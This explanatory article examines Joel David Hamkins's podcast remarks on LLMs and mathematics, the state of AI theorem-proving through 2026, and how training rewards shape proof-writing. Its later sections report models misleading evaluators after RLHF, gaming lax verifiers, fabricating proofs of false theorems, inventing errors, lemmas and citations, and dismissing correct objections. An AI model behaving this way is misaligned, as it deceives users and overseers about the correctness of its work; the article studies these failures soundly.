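# Joel David Hamkins's remarks on large language models and mathematics (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2025)

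## What did Hamkins say about AI and mathematics?

Joel David Hamkins is an American mathematician and philosopher who works on the logic of infinity. On 31 December 2025, the Lex Fridman Podcast released an almost four-hour interview with him, *Infinity, Paradoxes that Broke Mathematics, Gödel Incompleteness & the Multiverse*. Near the end, he and Fridman talked about artificial intelligence for a little under ten minutes. Hamkins said that AI systems had given him no help with mathematics, explained why he distrusts their arguments, and acknowledged that other mathematicians have had better luck. Headlines reported that AI had not helped him but omitted his remark about other mathematicians.

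Hamkins is a professor of logic at Notre Dame and previously held a chair at Oxford, according to his University of Notre Dame profile, *Joel David Hamkins*. He works mainly in set theory, the study of collections, especially infinite ones, which many mathematicians treat as the foundation of their subject. In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) argued that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that a statement can hold in one universe and fail in another. The usual view is that there is a single universe of sets, in which every question has a definite answer. His test case was the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of counting numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. He argued that mathematicians have already settled the question by learning in detail how the hypothesis behaves across universes, and that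 they should stop hoping for a new axiom that decides it. He also has the highest reputation score on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, so he has long practice in telling good arguments from bad ones.

Hamkins was talking about large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train them further to answer questions and solve problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most familiar example. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers.

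LLMs normally write informal proofs, in ordinary mathematical prose that human readers have to check. For example, you can prove informally that two even numbers have an even sum by writing them as 2a and 2b, which add up to 2(a + b). A formal proof states the same argument, including the definition of "even", in a strict formal language so that a computer can check every step. Lean is a programming language and proof checker for formal proofs. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* refused to trust an LLM for any proof that a person could not verify, and recommended proof checkers like Lean as the remedy. However, Lean only verifies the statement someone typed in, which may differ from the one they meant.

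### The exchange

Fridman brought up AI after Hamkins described his papers on infinite chess, which has a board without edges, and the co-author who kept finding flaws in his positions. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*, Fridman asked whether Hamkins saw AI as a potential great collaborator and what part such systems might play in future.

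Hamkins began by distinguishing current AI systems from future ones. He said he had tried various current systems, including paid models, and had not found them helpful at all, "basically zero". When he asked a mathematical question, he typically got "garbage answers that are not mathematically correct", and it frustrated him to point out the exact error and be told that the argument was fine. He called himself a skeptic about the value of current systems for mathematical reasoning, which seemed to him "not reliable".

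Hamkins did not name a model, describe a question he had asked one, or say when he had tried them, so listeners can check little of this account. Those details mattered in 2025 because a model from January could differ greatly from one from November.

Hamkins then conceded that he knew "for a fact" that several prominent mathematicians, for whom he has enormous respect, were reporting real help from AI. This often surprised him, because his own experience was the opposite. He suggested that his process might be no good, that he might not yet be interacting with the systems in the right way, and that he might need to improve his skill. He also wondered whether the ideas in those success stories really came from the mathematicians. For programming and image generation, however, he found AI "amazingly powerful and helpful".

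That last remark rules out dislike of the technology or inexperience with it as the explanation. He did not say why the same tools serve him so well in programming and so badly in mathematics. Part of the reason may be that a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, while someone has to check an informal proof line by line, and a single wrong line can invalidate it.

Hamkins then gave his reasons, chiefly that LLMs produce what sounds like a proof, which is different from a proof. He exempted systems tied to Lean, which he called "totally different". He worried about ordinary people who ask a chatbot for a mathematical argument. He used the word "dangerous" here to mean a dangerous source of mathematical error, in which somebody believes a false proof. The exchange does not touch on AI risk in the usual sense, such as people losing control of AI systems or using them to do harm,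 so it doesn't show where he stands on that debate.

His reasons don't quite fit the distinction he started from. If the problem lay only in current models, better models would fix it. But he also wondered, without pressing the point, whether any system could reach genuine mathematical insight by working from the way words appear on a page. That doubt, if sound, would apply to future models too. His own experience with AI in 2025 could therefore become outdated without undermining the argument about method.

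Fridman replied that getting good help from an LLM takes skill and patience, and Hamkins said this was "probably true". He added that he had to assume MathOverflow answers were part of the training data. Fridman said that in that case Hamkins was essentially talking to himself, and Hamkins replied, "Maybe".

### From "not helpful to me" to "useless"

Hamkins does not use the word "useless" anywhere in the exchange. The word comes from the Times of India, which reported that he had declared AI models useless for mathematics, and the reposts that repeated it go back to that report. Hamkins's statement, "It's not helpful to me," describes his own results and can be true even if AI helps his colleagues. The claim that the models are useless for mathematics would be false if they help any mathematician, including those Hamkins made a point of mentioning.

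Other coverage stayed closer to his words but still dropped a qualifier. In early January 2026, a user named ablaba posted *LLMs Are Currently Not Helpful at All for Math Research*, a link to an article on the news site OfficeChai, to Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. The headline keeps "currently" but omits "to me", and so becomes a claim about mathematical research in general.

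In much of the discussion under ablaba's link, readers disputed the headline. One found such "absolutist takes" hard to believe and suspected that senior people who dismiss AI have often tested it naively. Another called it a "skill issue" and objected that other people do find uses for the tools. Hamkins had already made both points about himself. Several readers contrasted him with Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had written favourably about AI in mathematics, and one said he would trust Tao over Hamkins. A better reply in the same thread was that the two men do different kinds of mathematics, Tao mainly analytic number theory and Hamkins logic and foundations. An LLM could easily be more useful in one field than in the other, in which case the two men would not be disagreeing.

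### What AI could do in mathematics at the end of 2025

The most famous result of the year came in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. That score is enough for a gold medal. Hamkins could not have been paying for either model, because both were internal, according to the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026). Olympiad problems are also a special case, because the people who set them know that a solution exists and that a gifted teenager can find it in an afternoon.

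In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2025) wrote in August that, after three years of trying commercially available models, he found them useful in his research for writing code to test examples, searching for papers that might be relevant, and helping with LaTeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. He thought they could by then solve a decent number of Olympiad problems and most homework problems in algebraic geometry. His list of uses is consistent with Hamkins's view that the models were no help with the mathematical argument itself.

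In October, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil announced that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and many are still open decades later. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found papers in which people had already solved the problems. Weil's post has since disappeared, according to The Decoder.

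GPT-5's actual contribution was still useful. The details came out a month later in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies. Half of its fourteen authors, including Weil, worked at OpenAI. The collection lists ten problems for which the model had found a published solution that Bloom's site did not yet record, and ten more for which it had found notable partial progress. One of the solutions was in a brief side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For problem 848, the model contributed a new idea that, together with suggestions from people on the site, led to a solution.

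Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI authors, also tested whether the model could improve on a recent theorem about gradient descent, a method that looks for the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The theorem concerns how large the step size η can be on a convex (bowl-shaped) function if each step is to gain no more than the one before. The first version of a human-written paper proved that η ≤ 1/L is small enough, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and that anything above 1.75/L can fail. A second version showed that 1.75/L is the exact limit. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, only the first version and asked for a better bound. After about seventeen and a half minutes, it returned 1.5/L with a proof, which he checked and found correct. The proof shows that each gain exceeds the next by at least (3/(2L) − η) times a squared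 quantity, so the gains cannot grow while η is at most 3/(2L).

Bubeck thought some experts could have done this in hours and most would have needed a few days. He mentioned that OpenAI's internal models, given a few hours, had found the full 1.75/L without seeing the paper. So at the end of 2025 OpenAI had stronger models than the ones it sold, which were the only ones Hamkins could speak about.

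The most useful account in the collection comes from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who does not work for OpenAI. He wrote that LLMs were "just beginning to be useful as research collaborators" and that none had yet made a decisive contribution to his work. They could find a reference for a definition he suspected was already in the literature, and they sometimes solved small, well-defined subproblems in seconds. In one case he wanted to know whether a certain family of functions is compact, meaning roughly that any infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that approaches a limit within the family. GPT-5 gave him a proof in 22 seconds. Gowers stressed that he would have expected to find such things himself before long.

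When he asked open-ended questions or offered only a sketch of an idea, the results were much worse. He got replies, including from GPT-5 Pro, that said his idea worked and gave details that did not hold up when checked. Hamkins described something similar. If Hamkins mostly asked the models open research questions, as would be natural for him, then "garbage" and "just beginning to be useful" may describe the same models. Hamkins did not say what he had asked, so this is a guess.

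By December, AI tools had solved several Erdős problems more or less automatically. A commenter on ablaba's link quoted Tao's account of the latest case, where Tao said that the proof, like the earlier ones, was not particularly novel. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge later described AI at the end of 2025 as "better at math than students but worse than professors". By that measure, it was not odd for a professor to find AI no help, though "basically zero" was at the low end of what mathematicians were reporting.

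About two weeks after the podcast, TechCrunch reported that a public version of ChatGPT had solved a version of an Erdős problem. Slashdot carried the story as *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. The model found a 2013 MathOverflow post by the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies on a similar problem, but its final proof differed from his and gave a more complete result. By September 2026, Litt was writing that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions".

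## Are language models built to be right or to sound right?

Hamkins's main argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that chat programs are "not designed to make a logically correct argument", has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers design LLMs to produce text that looks like a correct argument.
2. An argument can look correct without being correct.
3. People tend to trust an argument that looks correct.
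4. Therefore, LLMs will lead people who are not on their guard to believe false proofs.

Nobody disputes the second premise. Hamkins supported the third with a story from his time as a mathematics student at Caltech, when he began typing his homework in LaTeX, which was then fairly new. The pages looked beautiful to him, but he got terrible grades. He had only seen such typesetting in published books, where the mathematics was almost always right, so he read his own proofs too uncritically and missed what he called "bonehead mistakes".

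Typesetting used to be a fair sign that mathematics was correct, because publishers seldom paid to typeset unchecked work. It stopped being one once students could typeset their own work at home. LLMs have similarly made good mathematical prose a less reliable sign of correctness. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes how experienced mathematicians judge a proof by its "smell" before they check any step. This works on human proofs because people with poor mathematical intuition usually reveal it in other ways in their writing. An AI-generated argument can look flawless and still rest on a blunder, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

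Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that proofs by LLMs are harder to check than proofs by people. A referee can often concentrate on a proof's main idea, since a competent author will get the routine parts right, but an LLM can make a mistake anywhere. They expect checking to get harder as models improve, because people are bad at staying alert for rare errors. Drivers supervising a car's autopilot have the same difficulty. However, rarer errors mean fewer false proofs to catch, so a less watchful reader could end up with fewer false beliefs.

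The conclusion doesn't really depend on the first premise. If models write fluently and are sometimes wrong, they will mislead some readers whatever their developers intended. The first premise matters because it makes the problem look permanent, since improving a model built to look right would only make it better at looking right.

### A proof with a hidden step

A proof can read well but leave something out, as can happen with a standard theorem about countable sets. A set is countable if you can list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on. The theorem is that combining countably many countable sets gives a countable set.

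Hamkins explained it in the interview with a hotel that has a room for every natural number, and a train with infinitely many cars, each with infinitely many seats. The passenger in car c, seat s, goes to room 3ᶜ × 5ˢ. No two passengers share a room, because a number can be broken into primes in only one way. The usual proof of the general theorem copies this idea:

*Let A₀, A₁, A₂, … be countable sets. List the members of each Aₙ. Given any x in the union, let Aₙ be the first set that contains it and let k be its first position in the list for Aₙ. Send x to 3ⁿ × 5ᵏ. Different members go to different numbers, so the union is countable.*

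The hidden step is "List the members of each Aₙ". Aₙ is countable if at least one list of its members exists. An infinite set with one such list has infinitely many, and the proof has to choose one for every n at once. The train example requires no choice because the seats are already numbered, but in general nothing determines which list to use.

The axiom of choice fills the gap by allowing one to choose an element from each set in any family of non-empty sets at once. Hamkins illustrated it with Bertrand Russell's story of a rich man with infinitely many pairs of shoes and socks. His butler can take one shoe from every pair by always taking the left one, but no such rule works for identical socks. Set theorists write ZF for the standard axioms without choice and ZFC for the same axioms with it. The proof above works in ZFC but not in ZF, and no other proof can replace it there, because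 if ZF is consistent, it stays consistent when you add the claim that the real numbers, which are uncountable, are a countable union of countable sets.

Most mathematicians work in ZFC and would rightly accept the proof, but it would give a wrong answer to a set theorist who wanted to know what follows from ZF alone, without the axiom of choice. People also use the axiom without noticing. Hamkins said that "it's easy to just use it by accident", and that mathematicians who publicly attacked it in the early twentieth century often turned out to rely on it in their own work.

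### What does training reward?

Developers train an LLM in stages, and Hamkins's first premise fits some of them much better than others. The first stage is next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. For a text made of tokens x₁, …, x_T, a model with adjustable parameters θ gives a probability to each token in view of the ones before it. Training adjusts θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

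L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it probability 0.1. The formula doesn't account for whether the text is true, so a false proof in the training text counts as much as a true one. A model trained on textbooks that skip the choice of lists will learn to skip it too.

Tanswell and Berg go a little too far when they infer that the output is indifferent to truth. After "17 × 24 =" the next token is nearly always 408, and a model that has not seen this sum before can only predict that reliably if it has some way of multiplying. As long as most of the training text is right, being right lowers the loss, but only because it helps with prediction, so Hamkins's description fits this stage well. Klowden and Tao describe the models' design in almost the same terms.

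The later stages mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score usually comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will approve of. A bad proof scores well if it would convince the people whose judgements the second model imitates.

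In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training models for human approval. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge each answer within three minutes and each program within ten. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering run, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people thought of trying.

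The evaluators were in a hurry and none of the tasks was mathematical, so these numbers don't apply to a professor reading a proof. Still, the experiment produced the same fault Hamkins described, though nobody had designed the models to have it.

Verifiable rewards are harder to reconcile with his premise. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes them as scores from a deterministic checker, such as a program that compares the model's answer with a known one. The model gets the reward if the answers match, regardless of style. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit this method with taking LLMs from poor to near-perfect results within a year in some competitions that grade only the final answer. So by the time of the podcast, developers were already training models to get checkable answers right.

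The reward depended only on the final answer. A model that simplified 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes would earn the full reward, because the answer, 1/4, is correct even though the method is invalid. The checker can also be too lax. In a toy experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to turn six digits into a string of twelve, but the checker looks only at the last two, so a string that is wrong everywhere else earns as much as a correct one. Many theorems have no final answer to compare, only a proof.

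Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a model to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 0 if they were fatally flawed, 0.5 if they had minor errors and 1 if they were complete, and the model received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. At first, it could get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and making up the faults. The team added a second model to check whether the faults existed, and the average quality of the first model's reports, as judged by the second, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

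The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. If it keeps to the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m measures the quality of its self-assessment. Suppose the proof is worthless, so s = 0. A model that calls it perfect gets nothing, while one that admits the failure and explains it properly gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. This is close to the reverse of what Hamkins complained about, since the model loses reward by insisting that a bad argument is fine.

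This method works only as well as its grader. If the grader misses an error and gives the proof a 1, a model that also overlooks the error can get the full reward, while one that reports it and scores itself 0 gets 0.76. Using more models as graders helps only to a limited extent. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with promising arguments. He then reads each argument critically himself, because the models' errors are not independent and their agreement doesn't establish that the argument is correct.

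A newer method mixes the two aims that Hamkins contrasted. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to be cheap to run, without using Lean. The model first learned a good style of proof-writing by imitating about 7,500 proofs from DeepSeek's much larger model. The team kept the incorrect proofs because they might still help teach style, so Hamkins's premise is almost literally true of that stage. The model was then trained by reinforcement learning, with another LLM marking each proof from 0 to 7 against a detailed marking scheme. The schemes gave points for intermediate steps, so an unfinished proof could still earn part of the reward. The finished model scored 40% on a benchmark of Olympiad-style proofs, and 57% when it could work at much greater length.

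In all these later stages, the model learns to produce output that a checker accepts. A weak checker rewards proofs that merely look right. As the checker gets better at catching errors, producing correct proofs becomes the only dependable way to earn the reward, and the difference between training a model to be right and training it to sound right starts to disappear.

### Why Lean is "totally different"

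Lean is about as hard to fool as a proof checker can be. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's century-old definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Lean's rules are richer, but the principle is the same. A computer can check whether each step obeys the rules without understanding what the symbols mean, so a confident tone or handsome typesetting doesn't affect the result.

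Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof using Lean to check its proofs, so a proof with an invalid step received no reward. Klowden and Tao mention that its solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were correct but full of redundant or inexplicable steps. Hamkins had worried about the opposite problem, proofs that look right but are wrong.

Newer work applies formal checks to individual steps of reasoning. The method in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards each step that Lean accepts as well as the whole proof. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) extends formal checking to logic problems in ordinary language, where the usual reward depends only on the final answer.

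Lean can verify a statement that its author didn't mean. For example, according to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that this assumes natural numbers start at 1. If a translation into Lean lets them start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, so Lean will certify that the theorem is false, and a model in training would earn its full reward for that proof.

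The countable-union theorem raises a similar question about axioms. Lean's standard mathematical library assumes the axiom of choice, so Lean would accept a formal version of the proof. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, but so much of the library relies on choice that a set theorist could rarely use the list to determine whether a theorem needs it.

Tanswell and Berg think these gaps undo much of the benefit. If an LLM translates an informal proof into Lean, a rejection may only mean that the translation was bad, and an acceptance may apply to a trivial or altered theorem. They argue that a person would have to check the formal version, and that this is no easier than checking the original. This overstates the work, because the reader only has to examine the final statement, its definitions and any added axioms, and Lean can check the steps in between. The statement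 of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but checking takes more work when a statement depends on long definitions.

The difference between being right and sounding right matters now that formal proofs have grown far too long for anyone to read. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, in some 13 million lines of code, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Experts were satisfied with both formalizations. But they had found Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks, released in May, riddled with errors, so not every group's translations can be trusted. As recently as March, Klowden and Tao had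 estimated that formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as long as writing it.

Hamkins's distinction between Lean-based systems and ordinary chatbots has since become less clear. *Mathematics and AI*, by the Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026), describes single prompts that ask a model to solve a problem, write the paper and build a Lean certificate. But Lean checks only the formal proof, so the accompanying paper can still contain mistakes, and many results have no formal proof at all. Quanta Magazine reported that only about a third of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came with one.

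### Does insight need understanding?

Checking proofs in Lean doesn't address Hamkins's other doubt, whether a system that works from words on a page, without grasping the concepts, could reach genuine insight. Whether he was right depends on what it takes to grasp a concept. Grasping one could be an ability, in which case someone understands countability if they can use it in unfamiliar cases, explain it, and notice where a proof about it fails. Or it could be an inner state, such as having the idea in mind or knowing what the symbols are about, which a system might lack however well it performs.

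Tanswell and Berg support Hamkins on both counts. A mathematician who writes "We need to show" is reporting a plan. On their account, an LLM produces the same words without a plan, so it imitates mathematics without doing any. They sympathize with this argument but don't rely on it, because it could rule out every possible AI in advance. It also fits reasoning models less well, since their working includes approaches they later drop.

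Tanswell and Berg's main argument concerns ability. A model learns from finitely many examples, and any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. The model might have learned a rule that matches addition everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof, where 2 + 2 comes to 5. Past success can't rule this out. The same is true of people in principle, but people share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that their concepts rarely differ in this way. Tanswell and Berg conclude that trust in an LLM's proof can only be like trust in a probabilistic test for prime numbers, which can make the chance of error tiny without proving that a number is prime.

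This is a good reason not to accept an informal proof on a model's reputation. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a formal proof, because Lean would reject line 1,389. It also doesn't show that a model can't have insights. Someone who slightly misunderstands a concept can still find a new proof, which others can then check.

Klowden and Tao make the best case for the other side, though they don't credit current models with understanding. They warn that people who insist on a special human quality risk a "god of the gaps" position, in which the list of things only humans can do keeps shrinking. Chess was once a respected test of intelligence, but people largely stopped treating it as one after engines began to win. They suggest that some human thinking may not be much more sophisticated than the algorithms that imitate it.

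The list can shrink quickly. In March 2026 they wrote in their own paper that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. By September, Goldberg considered it undeniable that models had solved major problems, though she had not believed it until the end of July. If understanding is an ability, this is strong evidence against Hamkins's doubt. His account of the method was also incomplete, because a model that trains against Lean learns both from how other people's proofs read and from whether its own proofs work. If understanding is an inner state, the new theorems don't settle whether models have it, but then we can't use its absence to predict what they will fail to prove.

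Insight can also mean what a reader gains from a proof. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give little idea of why the theorem holds or where else the method might work. Training a model only for formal correctness does not reward it for explaining either. Such a model could settle an open question and leave mathematicians knowing little beyond the answer.

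## Do models give wrong proofs and defend them?

Hamkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI systems gave him wrong mathematics and answered his corrections with "Oh, it's totally fine." If a person did that, he said, he "would simply refuse to talk to that person again".

The second fault matters more to anyone who wants to work with a model, because a colleague who is often wrong can still be very useful if they listen to objections. Hamkins was such a colleague himself when his co-author corrected his infinite chess positions.

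Objections can be mistaken too, and a model that accepts a mistaken one is guilty of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. So there are four cases:

| | The model accepts the objection | The model rejects the objection |
|---|---|---|
| **The objection is correct** | The model admits a real error | Hamkins's complaint |
| **The objection is wrong** | Sycophancy | The model defends a sound proof |

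To a user who feels sure of an objection, a model defending a bad proof looks the same as one defending a good proof. Making a model less likely to defend wrong proofs, which was Hamkins's complaint, can also easily make it more sycophantic, and vice versa. A model could avoid the first fault entirely by accepting every objection, or the second by rejecting them all.

A fair test therefore needs both the share of correct objections that the model rejects, r, and the share of wrong objections that it accepts, a. Suppose a model ignores an objection's content and accepts it with a fixed probability q. Then r = 1 − q and a = q, so r + a = 1 whatever q is. Only a total well below 1 would show that the model can tell correct objections from wrong ones.

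### Two trials in set theory

Two people who know set theory well have written up exchanges like the ones Hamkins described. In *Using general purpose LLMs to help with set theory questions*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2025) describes trying Gemini and ChatGPT on their default settings about three weeks before the podcast came out.

Cantor's theorem says that every set has more subsets than members. Pruss first asked whether a stronger version can be proved without the axiom of choice. Gemini attempted a proof by contradiction, correctly derived several consequences, and then wrongly claimed to have reached a contradiction. When Pruss accepted its offer to explain one step, the explanation used the axiom of choice, which he had expressly ruled out, without saying so, much as the countable-union proof does. Gemini admitted this when he objected, but defended itself by saying that it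 had used only a weaker, widely accepted form of the axiom. That was true but irrelevant. ChatGPT's proof failed in a different way. Pruss got a correct answer from MathOverflow.

His second question was about compact Hausdorff spaces, a well-behaved kind of topological space. He asked whether there is a limit to how large such a space can be if it has no uncountable collection of non-empty, pairwise disjoint open sets. There is no limit, because products of copies of a two-point space can be as large as you like. Gemini said there is a limit, and cited a "deep" result from 1974 as showing that every such space is separable, meaning that some countable set of points meets every non-empty open set.

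Pruss then asked ChatGPT whether these spaces are always separable. It answered that the ZFC axioms don't settle the matter. This is wrong, because the claim can be disproved from those axioms. In a new session, Gemini gave essentially the same wrong answer, contradicting its earlier one. When Pruss asked ChatGPT the original question directly, it answered correctly, but its argument relied on the reverse of the inequality it had just stated. Pruss still thought Gemini had helped, because it had connected the two questions and he could work out the answer from there. He later added that Gemini 3 Pro had answered the original question correctly.

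In *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila describes giving the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 a deliberately misleading prompt. He asked it to find the mistake in "the incorrect proof" of a theorem from one of his own papers, which had stood up to scrutiny and been accepted by a journal. The theorem concerns inaccessible and measurable cardinals, two kinds of very large infinite number. In ZFC, the smallest measurable cardinal is bigger than the smallest inaccessible one. Without the axiom of choice they can be the same, and the theorem says that if they are, the universe of sets contains a smaller universe in which some cardinal is measurable to a very high degree.

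ChatGPT looked for a mistake and claimed that the proof relied on the two cardinals still coinciding inside a certain smaller universe. The proof doesn't rely on this, and the two cardinals cannot coincide there because that universe obeys the axiom of choice. Karagila replied that the argument works by repeatedly applying a result called the Mitchell covering lemma. ChatGPT told him "your objection is correct" and moved the alleged mistake to the use of that lemma. It then maintained this new objection, even when he cited the relevant definitions and theorems, until he ran out of tokens.

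Karagila was right, but ChatGPT was attacking a correct proof rather than defending a wrong one, so the exchange doesn't quite match Hamkins's complaint. It does contain both bad cases in the table. ChatGPT accepted the false claim in the first message, then rejected correct objections to the errors it had invented to support that claim. Its stubbornness may have come from its sycophancy. When Karagila asked again on another day without suggesting anything was wrong, ChatGPT said the proof seemed to hold up.

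Karagila had mixed results with Gemini 3. In "thinking" mode, it judged the proof probably correct, and it corrected a false claim about a related result when he asked for a reference. In "Pro" mode, it claimed to have found a mistake in Lemma 3.2, but the paper has no such lemma. Gemini then said the authors had removed it in a revision. When Karagila challenged that too, Gemini said the problem was in a part of the paper he hadn't asked about.

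These trials make Hamkins's account easy to believe, since they involve his field and models from about the same time. But they can't show how common the behaviour was, because each man wrote up only a handful of chats, and bad exchanges make more interesting blog posts.

### Proofs of false theorems

Measurements of wrong proofs go back to early 2025, when *Proof or Bluff?* tested LLMs on writing proofs for that year's US Mathematical Olympiad. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), a follow-up on false theorems by some of the same researchers, notes that models had often given convincing but flawed proofs even when the statement was true.

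The follow-up started with more than 600 problems from 2025 school competitions. GPT-5 mini, a small model, turned each one into a plausible false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reworded the statements and removed the obvious ones, leaving 504. One original problem asks for every function f, defined on the integers from 10¹⁰⁰ up, that satisfies f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y) for a fixed positive integer c. Only the function that is always zero works. The altered problem asks for a proof that some other function works too.

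A response counted as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and made up a proof. GPT-5 mini classified each response by a vote over three calls, a method that agreed with human labels 95% of the time on a sample of 250. GPT-5 had the lowest sycophancy rate of the ten models, at 29.0% of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 37.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%.

GPT-5 did worse on problems that required a proof rather than just a final answer, with a rate of 38.9%. The rate was 21.5% when it could prove the original theorem and 47.7% when it couldn't. This is a concern for researchers, who mostly ask about statements that are hard to prove and often don't know whether they are true. The paper came out in October 2025, so it covers the kind of paid model Hamkins could have been using. It supports his first criticism, that models give wrong proofs that look right. It doesn't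 directly test his second, that they defend those proofs, because the false claim is in the problem itself, as it was in Karagila's first message, and nobody objects to the proof after the model writes it.

Models have since become far better at proving true statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report from the testing platform MathArena, scores GPT-5.5 at 98% on the 2026 US Olympiad, after researchers reviewed every solution by hand. It also warns that LLMs "frequently claim to prove false statements". MathArena now tests for this with 87 false claims based on recent research papers.

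### How often do models get research problems wrong?

Olympiad problems are a poor guide to how AI handles a professor's research questions. A group of mathematicians started the First Proof project to test AI on such questions. According to the project's first paper, *First Proof* (2026), most of the ten questions came from lemmas in larger works, and the answers were not yet public. In February 2026, the team posted the questions online and gave everyone a week to try them with AI.

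*AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, complaining that "90 percent of the time it will come up with a solution" and sound confident about it. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports her later estimate that AI had solved six to eight of the ten problems, though nobody formally graded the answers. Daniel Litt also thought the models had solved perhaps eight, and added in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that they had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", the word Hamkins had used. Nobody knows how many attempts there were, so the failure rate for this round is unknown.

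*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two experts read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

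Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this total combines the results of all the systems. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's model, produced passing solutions to six problems. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro itself produced five each, and Princeton's Momus, whose run had technical faults, produced one. In total, 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Excluding Momus, 13 of the remaining 29 failed.

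So in June 2026, a mathematician who put a hard research question to one of the best public systems had a roughly even chance of getting a wrong or seriously incomplete proof. The odds were worse with ordinary settings. In April, the problems' contributors had tried the ten problems on several strong models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of them. But three of the four systems gave passing answers to a problem from computability theory, a branch of logic close to Hamkins's own work.

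The referees often found that a solution covered the routine parts in great detail but rushed through the hardest step. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or to papers that didn't contain it. In the worst case, a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The theorem was essentially the statement it had to prove, and it doesn't appear in that paper.

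At least four of the 22 failed solutions included an admission that they were incomplete. The editors mention no such admission in their summaries of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failures. However, OpenAI supplied that model's prompt, which told it not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", so it might have produced such admissions more often with a different prompt.

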